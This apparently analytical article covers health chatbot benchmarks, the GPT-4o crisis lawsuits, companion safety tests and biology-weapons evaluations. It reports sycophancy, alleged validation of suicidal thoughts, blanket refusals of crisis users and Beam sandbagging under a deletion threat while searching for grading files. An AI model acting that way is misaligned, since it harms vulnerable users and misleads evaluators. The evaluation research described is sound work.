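HealthBench, an OpenAI test from 2025, is a serious attempt to improve on exam questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The model writes a reply, and a grader marks it against a rubric that assigns points to things a good reply should or should not contain.

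In an invented example of rubric grading, a man writes that he has a sudden, terrible headache and asks which painkiller to take. The rubric gives ten points for telling him to go to hospital at once, five for asking about a stiff neck and five for naming a bleed around the brain as a possible cause, so a perfect reply earns 20. It takes off eight for telling him to rest. An exam question could not measure most of this.

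It would also earn 20 if the hospital advice came in the fourth paragraph, after migraine, dehydration and tension, and the man stopped reading at migraine. The physicians could add a criterion for putting urgent advice first, but they would still be guessing what he would do. The man's message is also fixed in the test, so the score doesn't show whether a real patient would have mentioned that the headache was sudden.

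People without medical training may not notice when a reply is poor. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians saw clear differences between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions, while laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A rubric that rewards completeness could therefore push a model towards answers that patients can't use. The panel had only ten laypeople and five physicians, so these findings justify further study but not firm conclusions.

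HealthBench exposed real weaknesses. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average score doubled within a year, but that scores dropped by a third in the worst case. Models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context, which both matter a great deal in conversations like those in the Oxford trial.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

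GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are long out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* said that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data showing that many of them make far fewer common mistakes, including in potentially urgent situations. That is plausible, but data on a model's mistakes can't show how many people with a bad headache go to the hospital after consulting it. A GP who helped run the Oxford trial says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

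*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the dedicated health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) shows that this figure comes from only four cases and 64 responses. The paper ran the same cases on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models, and argues that the format of such a test affects how often a model appears to fail. Researchers wrote the messages in both studies, so neither can show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

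*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that models would adopt a made-up condition that the patient suggested, or change their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. This is the same sycophancy as in the April 2025 update, in a more dangerous setting. But the study switched off the models' reasoning modes and used more clinical language than most patients would, so it is hard to say how often this happens in practice.

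The best results come from a Google study of people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using set medical questions or questions the model came up with, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

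Participants later reported the diagnosis a health professional had given them, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average for the four interviewing versions than for the one that let users lead. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from a medical textbook or from the model. This is good evidence that a developer can recover some of the information lost in the Oxford trial by changing the instructions to a fairly modest model. It also supports the view of Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, who told heise online that a medical chatbot should take a structured history.

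Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of conditions, not what the user concluded from it, and they had no group using a search engine. In the Oxford trial, a correct condition mentioned in the conversation often didn't help the user. So the study may have fixed the chatbot's lists without showing whether users reach the right conclusions.

In a smaller study at a Boston clinic, 98 patients talked to Google's chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the final diagnosis in more than half of cases. The doctors who watched the conversations never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). By the rule of three,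 98 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of conversations needing one. The study had no comparison group, and every patient was about to see a doctor who had the transcript, a backup that someone alone at home with a "terrible" headache doesn't have.

Models have clearly improved, and interviewing users helps. These studies didn't measure whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine, so that question is still open. A Chinese trial may help answer it. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists a comparison of AI assistance with ordinary internet search that had 6,360 participants and was completed in July 2025. The Oxford team also plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over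 time.

### Testing the model with its users

Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares this kind of testing to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a medicine stays the same after its trial, and language models can be replaced before the results are published. The Oxford results appeared about 16 months after the last participant finished, when OpenAI had already phased out GPT-4o, so they came too late to inform that model's release.

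Most of that delay came after the data collection, which took less than eight weeks. The researchers paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' time, the software and the analysis would add a good deal, but the total would be small for a company that trains frontier models. Once the scenarios and the scoring exist, a developer can reuse them for the next model if it keeps them out of the training data.

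Written scenarios also have limits. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network at Stanford that evaluates AI, told CNA that people may ask about made-up cases differently from how they would ask about their own health. Real patients know their bodies better than a participant knows a paragraph of text, but they may also be frightened or in pain. All ten scenarios concerned physical complaints, so the results don't cover conversations about suicide or delusion. The great advantage of scenarios is that nobody gets hurt when the chatbot is wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only once models do well.

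Question sets and rubrics are still worth running first, because a model that gives bad advice when tested alone is unlikely to help a confused user. If a model passes, the developer needs to run a trial with a control group, like the trials that measure whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, and should score what people decide to do. The developer could also commit in advance to a release rule, such as requiring that people using the chatbot recognise emergencies at least as often as people using a search engine.

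## Users in crisis and the lawsuits over GPT-4o

Nobody could responsibly run a trial like Oxford's on people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality, so much of the public evidence about what chatbots tell such users comes from lawsuits. Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Some plaintiffs say the company cut the model's safety testing from months to about a week.

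### The shortened tests of May 2024

IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports on complaints that two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers filed in November 2025. The lawyers allege that Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered GPT-4o to launch on 13 May, which left one week for months of planned tests. OpenAI had spent months evaluating the earlier GPT-4. The lawyers also say that OpenAI's own preparedness team later acknowledged that the process had been "squeezed".

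In July 2024, long before the lawsuits, The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The complaints may well draw on the Post's report, so the two are not necessarily independent confirmations.

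The preparedness team looks for model abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as help with weapons. Its tests would not normally include a long conversation with a suicidal teenager, so OpenAI could have spent months on them without learning anything about how the model responds to users in crisis. A more damaging charge than rushing those tests would be that OpenAI had no adequate test for such conversations.

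IBTimes UK quotes an admission by OpenAI under a heading about GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, but OpenAI was apologising for the sycophantic update of April 2025.

| Claim | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google | Alleged |
| OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week | Alleged, and reported by The Washington Post; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
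| The April 2025 update made GPT-4o too sycophantic | Admitted by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations | Admitted by OpenAI in August 2025 |
| GPT-4o caused or contributed to users' deaths | Alleged; OpenAI disputes it, and no court has decided |

### The lawsuits so far

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o helped their son plan his suicide and draft a note, and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

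Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. She alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025. She also alleges that the chatbot validated those thoughts and urged Alice to keep talking to it instead of to the people around her, and that OpenAI never alerted Alice's family or a crisis service. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

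By then at least 18 related cases had joined a coordinated proceeding in California, in which one court handles the questions they share. The proceeding is officially called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs. In October 2026 the group announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15 and whose family says he had no history of mental illness. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

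Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company hid serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children and vulnerable people. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT is no substitute for mental health care and that it keeps improving its responses with help from experts. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa's suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

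Counting Florida's case, nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they could reach different conclusions about the same tests.

### Whether longer testing would have prevented a death

Suppose OpenAI had taken the planned months. To conclude that a particular person would have lived, one has to believe that:

1. the extra time would have gone into testing long conversations with people in crisis;
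2. those tests would have exposed the fault;
3. OpenAI would have fixed it and not overruled the result;
4. the fix would have held in this person's conversations;
5. better replies would have changed what the person did.

If each of the five steps were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, but anyone making the argument needs to judge how likely each step is.

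The dates also make it harder to link the case to GPT-4o's pre-release testing. Carrier's count of 41 messages begins in January 2024, about four months before GPT-4o launched, so an earlier model may have received some of them. Alice died almost 14 months after the launch. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o several times by then, and tests in May 2024 could not have covered the later versions.

Population figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death either. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1%, there would be about 720 more deaths, but a family could not tell from the statistics whether their relative's was one of them. Likewise, if it lowered the rate by 1%, nobody could identify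 the people it had saved.

The families could still win despite these obstacles. In California, plaintiffs in product cases generally have to show that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm. The families can use the conversations to argue this, without proving what another month of testing would have found. The testing record may still matter as evidence of what OpenAI knew or could easily have learned. It may matter more for the states, because a claim that a company misled people about safety usually does not require proof of what caused any one death.

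### How many people are in such conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

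OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could move the estimates substantially. If the detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false flags a week, equal to a third of the total for suicidal planning. It probably also misses some people who hide what they intend. The figures count signs in text, not diagnoses, and do not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse or how well it replied.

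A chatbot that responded badly to only 1.4% of those 1.2 million people would still fail 16,800 of them every week.

### When a refusal is the wrong answer

A tester first has to decide what a good reply looks like. Refusal is usually safe when a user asks for help building a weapon, and many tests only count refusals. A model that refused every message about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test but give no help to the people who sent those messages.

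Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says a safety evaluation should measure whether a reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its conclusion about refusals: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." According to Business Standard, the guidance says a suicidal person may need an empathetic reply and help reaching human support.

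A test needs to count both how often a model gives harmful help and how often it withholds proper help. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which sets out criteria for researchers seeking grants from the company, requires both. It also asks for cases of varying severity and for clinical experts to help decide the borderline ones. A novelist or a suicide prevention researcher may use some of the same words as a person in danger, so a test that contains only messages from people in danger would reward a model for treating everyone as if they were in danger.

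Under the November guidance, a model fails an entire simulated conversation if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point, Business Standard reports. This strictness is reasonable because a single inappropriate reply may do harm that the other replies don't undo. But it also makes longer tests harder to pass, even when the model's error rate stays the same. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each reply will fail about 18% of 20-reply conversations. The rule also treats a clumsy phrase the same as a dangerous one, unless the developer reports severity separately.

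### Single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic has published results for its own models on three kinds of crisis test. The first uses single messages from people at clear risk, and the second uses conversations over several turns. The third, like Anthropic's sycophancy test on relationship advice, has newer models continue older models' real conversations, here about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder for the model to change its approach.

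| Share of appropriate responses | Single message, clear risk | Conversation over several turns | Real conversation, continued partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are practically tied on single messages, but Sonnet fails three times as often as Opus on the continued conversations. A developer that ran only the single-message test would have no reason to prefer one model to the other for people in crisis.

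The difference between the columns reflects different standards as well as different conversation lengths. The multi-turn test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. These models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced them. The company ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the consumer app, to see the model's underlying tendencies. Those tendencies are sensible to study, but the results do not show how the full product behaves, and under Anthropic's own criteria, researchers should test in the setting they are making claims about.

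OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. A test for this has to compare conversations of different lengths.

### Conversations of one, three, five and seven turns

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, confidant or romantic partner. They created 1,300 situations, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation, hate speech and drug abuse. Each situation has a user with a particular background, a companion character suited to that user and a short scenario.

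Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions that named the harmful behaviour being tested and directed it to apply pressure. The model under test played the companion and received only its character description and the conversation. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the transcript and marked it unsafe if the companion had shown the harmful behaviour. Liao and colleagues generated a new set of conversations for each length and tested ten models, five of which appear here.

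| Unsafe conversations | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

MiniMax-M3 looks slightly safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash after one turn but fails more than twice as often after seven. Of all the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, only 16.4% did so in the first reply, and 43.6% were still safe after the third. This is strong evidence against relying on single messages to choose between models.

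It is weaker evidence that safe behaviour declines during a conversation. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, even if it is no worse at turn seven than at turn one. If every turn carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would go wrong, far more than the 28.1% that did. The timing of the failures is also evidence against a steady decline. Among conversations that were still safe, the risk of a first failure works out at about 6% per turn in turns two and three and about 3% in turns six and seven. Models that are easily misled may fail early, leaving more resistant models in the later turns, which would hide some of the decline. These averages cannot separate that change in the mix of models from a change in how safely each model behaves.

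The simulated user also behaves differently depending on the length of the conversation. About 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations had gone wrong by the first reply, half the rate in the one-turn test. A simulated user with only one message probably puts all its pressure into that message.

None of these percentages estimates how often a companion app harms a suicidal person. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 27% of the infidelity scenarios but almost never in several of the general categories, so its overall rate is a poor guide to how it handles any single danger. GPT-4o mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the model in the lawsuits, and its results can't be treated as GPT-4o's. Seven turns is also far shorter than the months of conversation that the plaintiffs describe.

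### Whether a simulated user resembles a real one

Liao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to play the user because it provoked more failures than the other models they tried. Like the stubborn simulated user in the 25-turn sycophancy test, it is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often real users come to harm. A model may also play much the same patient every time, as happened in the Oxford study.

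In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to build more lifelike simulated patients. They started from 516 published reports of psychotherapy cases and described each patient as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviours and events that influence one another. For example, anxiety might keep a patient from talking about a problem, which increases isolation and then anxiety. The simulator hides some of these links at first, but something in the conversation may bring them out. The researchers trained the simulator to favour conversations from which, once finished, a second model could accurately reconstruct the network.

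Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each described a kind of patient they knew well, then interviewed SimAI and three rival patient simulators for 15 minutes each. They rated SimAI the most authentic of the four, with an average of 4.60 out of 5. One praised the short, exhausted answers it gave as a severely depressed patient, such as "Numb". But it scored 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best rival.

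Li and colleagues then had 42 simulated users hold long conversations with three older models. GPT-4o showed the highest risk and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The failures included agreeing too much with harmful reasoning and giving bad advice about what to do next. Experts had found similar failures by playing vulnerable users themselves.

That agreement and the professionals' ratings are encouraging, but neither shows that a real patient would have reacted to the chatbot in the same way. The training rewarded SimAI for matching its own network, which may be wrong about what drives people. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and want researchers to compare simulated conversations with how real people behave over time. Until someone does, results like these are better for finding faults and comparing models than for predicting harm after release.

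### Errors by automated judges

Clinicians cannot read tens of thousands of test conversations, so a model usually grades them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these graders may miss harmful information or favour longer replies or models from their own company. A grader may also pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though harmful content follows it.

Liao and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even an accurate judge can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose a judge catches 95% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If a model fails half the time, the measured failure rate would be 48.5%. If it fails 1% of the time, the measured rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, because the wrongly flagged safe conversations outnumber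 the unsafe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's 1.2% on single turns is only about 16 conversations, so a few wrong verdicts would change it noticeably.

The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. Liao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts as the labels for a second test, in which a model is given a conversation up to a certain reply and classifies that reply as safe or as showing a particular kind of harm. Sonnet 5 itself reached only 72% accuracy against its own earlier verdicts, though the second task was different and harder.

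Human experts are an imperfect standard too. In OpenAI's October 2025 work, clinicians who graded replies to people in serious distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A developer can still have experts read every conversation that the judge marks unsafe and a random sample of those it marks safe. The sample matters more for users, because dangerous replies that the judge wrongly marks safe will otherwise reach the public.

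### Harm that builds up over months

Some of the alleged harms would be hard to recognise even in a carefully graded conversation. Habib's family says that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him that life was suffering. If that is accurate, his conversations would not have resembled test messages from people in obvious crisis until it was too late. Testers would need to simulate users who begin in good health, and have judges look for changes in them over weeks.

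Alice Carrier's case, as her mother describes it, should be easier to test for. She allegedly expressed suicidal thoughts roughly 41 times in 18 months. Anthropic runs a small model that scans active conversations in the Claude app and shows a banner with crisis services when it detects a risk. Before release, a developer could write an artificial 18-month message history with 41 such statements among ordinary requests for computer help, run it through the complete product, and count how many of the statements led to an offer of human support.

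## Biological and chemical weapons: what test scores can rule out

A developer can test how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user by inventing the user's message history, but it cannot test weapons uplift by asking volunteers to build a biological weapon and counting how many succeed. Bengio and colleagues warn that studying AI help with weapons, or publishing the results, may break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Sets of written questions cost even less, and they supply much of the evidence in system cards.

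Developers compare the results with a capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", which in biology includes giving novices meaningful help in making known threats. Whether a model is below the threshold depends on what people could do with it in the real world, and inferring that from a question set requires several assumptions.

### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

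Suppose a test has a model work out why ordinary virology experiments failed. If making a weapon requires solving problems like these, a model that cannot solve them even at its best cannot give a novice all the help they need.

A high score doesn't show that a model would help someone build a weapon. Even a model that answers every question may be of little use to someone who has no equipment, no laboratory experience and no way to get the materials. Some experts consulted in research that Bengio and colleagues review think those obstacles remain serious for novices.

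*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example in which a developer commits in advance to a cut-off of 60%, the score of science undergraduates on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only some evidence that the model has this ability, so the developer must test further.

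How much a score should change an evaluator's estimate of risk depends on the test. In the invented figures below, an evaluator initially sees a 30% chance that a model could give a novice meaningful help towards a weapon.

| Kind of test | Chance that a dangerous model scores low | Chance that a safe model scores low | Risk after a low score | Risk after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary ability, careful testing | 5% | 70% | 3% | 58% |
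| Same test, little effort to get the model's best | 40% | 80% | 18% | 56% |
| Test that is too easy | 1% | 5% | 8% | 31% |

A low score on the careful test cuts the estimated risk to a tenth of what it was, but an evaluator who sees the same score on the careless test should still be worried. The easy test is nearly useless because almost every model gets a high score, which leaves the evaluator's estimate about where it started.

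### Question sets that models have outgrown

Several of the best-known biology tests are now too easy in this sense. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which measures how well a model can help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outscored 94% of the experts, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. SecureBio tested another model before its release and found that one version outperformed every expert.

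The format of the questions can also hide progress, making a new model look no better than an old one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of the virology test. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. In the format SecureBio recommends, the model must select every correct statement and no wrong ones, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

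Guessing is unlikely to produce a perfect answer in the harder format. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to tick each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right with four statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

Even so, current models do well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, a model that anyone can download. The company tested Beam and 12 other downloadable models on four sets of biology questions, three in the harder format and one with free-form answers.

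| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology, written answers | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

The comparison with experts is inexact. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, for instance, the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields, while the models answered all of them. But the gaps between the models' and experts' scores are large, and even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test. If scoring below the experts is taken to rule out danger, that test can no longer rule it out for any of these models.

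### What the companies concluded in 2025

In the spring of 2025, three leading companies had scores like these and did not all reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and placed both models below the High threshold, including in biology and chemistry. OpenAI published results from four biology tests. It described one as close to saturation, meaning too easy to separate strong models, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI also warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known threats.

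Critics accepted that o3 might well be below the threshold, but they could not see how OpenAI had reached that conclusion from those results. OpenAI had not explained what score would have changed its mind. Because o3 gave expert-level answers, OpenAI must have relied on something else to conclude that the model was safe, and readers could not check what it was.

They had a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, which said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help "consistently or completely" with the hardest stages of the work. The company compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores to Google's six results, Gemini was ahead on three and plausibly level on the other three. (For virology this flatters Gemini, which took the easier format while the experts took the harder one.)

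Anthropic drew both praise and criticism for how it handled its two new models that May. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold, so it released the model under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Bengio and colleagues explain that testing hadn't shown the model was dangerous, but Anthropic thought further testing might. This seems the right way to handle an inconclusive result when the possible harm is so large.

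Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without those protections. It said the model was below the thresholds of concern and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Opus 4. That is a weak argument, because a less capable model can still be dangerous. Anthropic had said of an earlier model that one of its biology question sets was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that the scores were under the threshold but did not repeat the warning.

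A company can reasonably defend requiring very high scores before it treats a model as dangerous. Real weapons work probably requires keeping track of a project for months and learning from one's own failures, which question sets don't test, so a model could beat experts on every question set and still be of little practical help. But a company that makes this defence must be relying on something other than the scores to show that its model is safe, and it should explain what that is.

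Later in 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry. The company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level and called the decision precautionary. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's own rules and also got extra protections. In these cases, test results, or at least the companies' inability to get a reassuring result, changed what the companies did, which some critics had doubted would ever happen.

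### Getting the model's best performance

A low score helps rule out a dangerous capability only if the evaluators tried hard to raise it. The clearest measured gap between testers' results comes from outside biology. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next version, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's tests, so the two testers' results for Sonnet 3.6 differed by about ten times as much as Anthropic's results for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and readers could not tell how much of the gap with METR this explained.

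A model may score low for mundane reasons, such as lacking a tool that any user would give it, stopping too early, or putting the right answer in the wrong format. Reflection found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions, which made the scoring program treat good answers as missing. The company fixed this for every model before scoring. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of various standing instructions on a small coding model, which did best on written chemistry and biology questions when given none.

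The result also depends on how many attempts are counted. On one computer-based biology task with ten targets, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82.1%. With three attempts at each target, it solved all ten at least once. The right figure to use depends on the user. Meta counts the best of ten attempts when it tests hacking, since a hacker can see at once whether he has broken in. For biology it reports the average. The average makes sense if the user is a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, but less so if he has some training or can check the answer with a second model.

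An attacker can also retrain a model whose weights are public. Meta left this out of its tests because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, though it says it intends to explore retraining in future. The assumption is doubtful, because a single expert could retrain the model and post the result online for novices to use.

A model may also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's replay study showed that GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every traditional safety test as a test. To see whether a model would hide its abilities, Reflection told Beam that it would be deleted if it was found to have advanced knowledge, then checked whether it began getting questions wrong. Beam reliably did so on at least a tenth of the questions. A second model monitoring Beam's output detected this with high accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, hardly reacted to the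 same threat.

This shows that a current model can underperform when given a reason to, but it isn't evidence that Beam's biology scores are too low, because nobody makes such a threat in an ordinary biology test. In the biology task with ten targets, Beam also searched its computer for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers, but found none. Another model, GLM-5.2, didn't search and solved every target at the first attempt, so searching doesn't seem to explain which models did well.

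### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards prevent it"

Once a company can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to argue that people cannot access it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all adopted some version of this argument by the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes putting protections in place while the company was still investing in studies of what novices can do in a laboratory.

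The thresholds have levels. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card covers a model specialised in biology that the company judged to be High but below Critical, the next level up. Meta distinguishes between people with low or moderate skills getting medium-impact weapons and highly skilled people getting high-impact biological weapons, and wants to prevent both.

Testing whether a model can help novices requires a different test from testing whether it can help experts. A novice may gain a lot from a clear explanation of something every virologist knows. An expert gains only from what he couldn't have worked out himself, or not as quickly. Beating the average expert on a question set is therefore relevant to whether a model can help novices, but a test of whether it can help experts has to be hard for the best people in the field. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether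 AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient.

The new argument also changes the question for testers from whether the model can do something at all to how often its protections fail. Even rare failures matter. If a filter lets through one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The company can lower that chance by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but no test of single messages would measure that effect.

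Reflection tested refusals with a SecureBio set of 398 high-risk biology requests, which a model should refuse, and 144 harmless ones, which it should answer. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and responded properly to 97.2% of the harmless ones. Only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more of the high-risk requests, at 77.1%, and ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36%. A wrong or incomplete answer counts as a failure to refuse, so these results don't measure how often a model gave successful help. Safeguards that work in single-message tests can also fail over a longer exchange.

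For downloadable models like Beam, refusals are a weak defence because users can remove them. Reflection therefore relies instead on what it calls marginal risk. It rates Beam's effect on biological weapons as "Limited", partly because comparable models are already public and partly because of other evidence, including a small trial with novices. Meta reached its verdict on the coding model similarly, by showing that it did no better than three existing open models.

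The argument has some merit, because one more model makes little difference to an attacker who can already download an equally good one. But it can also justify a long series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, that together increase risk substantially. Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, 0.3 percentage points above GLM-5.2, and is now part of the baseline for the next company. The argument also assumes that the earlier releases were acceptable, and nobody can take them back if they weren't.

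A company that keeps its model's weights private has to protect them from theft, because a thief gets the model without the filters. Safeguards like these filters therefore depend on the company's computer security as well as on testing.

### Testing with the safeguards off and on

A test with the safeguards off, or pre-mitigation test, measures what someone could do with a stolen or successfully manipulated model. A post-mitigation test measures what the released product will do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both, and work through the possible combinations:

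- If the model lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, it is probably safe to release, perhaps even with its weights.
- If it lacks dangerous abilities but answers dangerous requests, it may be safe for now, but its successor won't be unless the company improves the safeguards.
- If it has dangerous abilities but refuses, the company may be able to offer it online, and must guard the weights.
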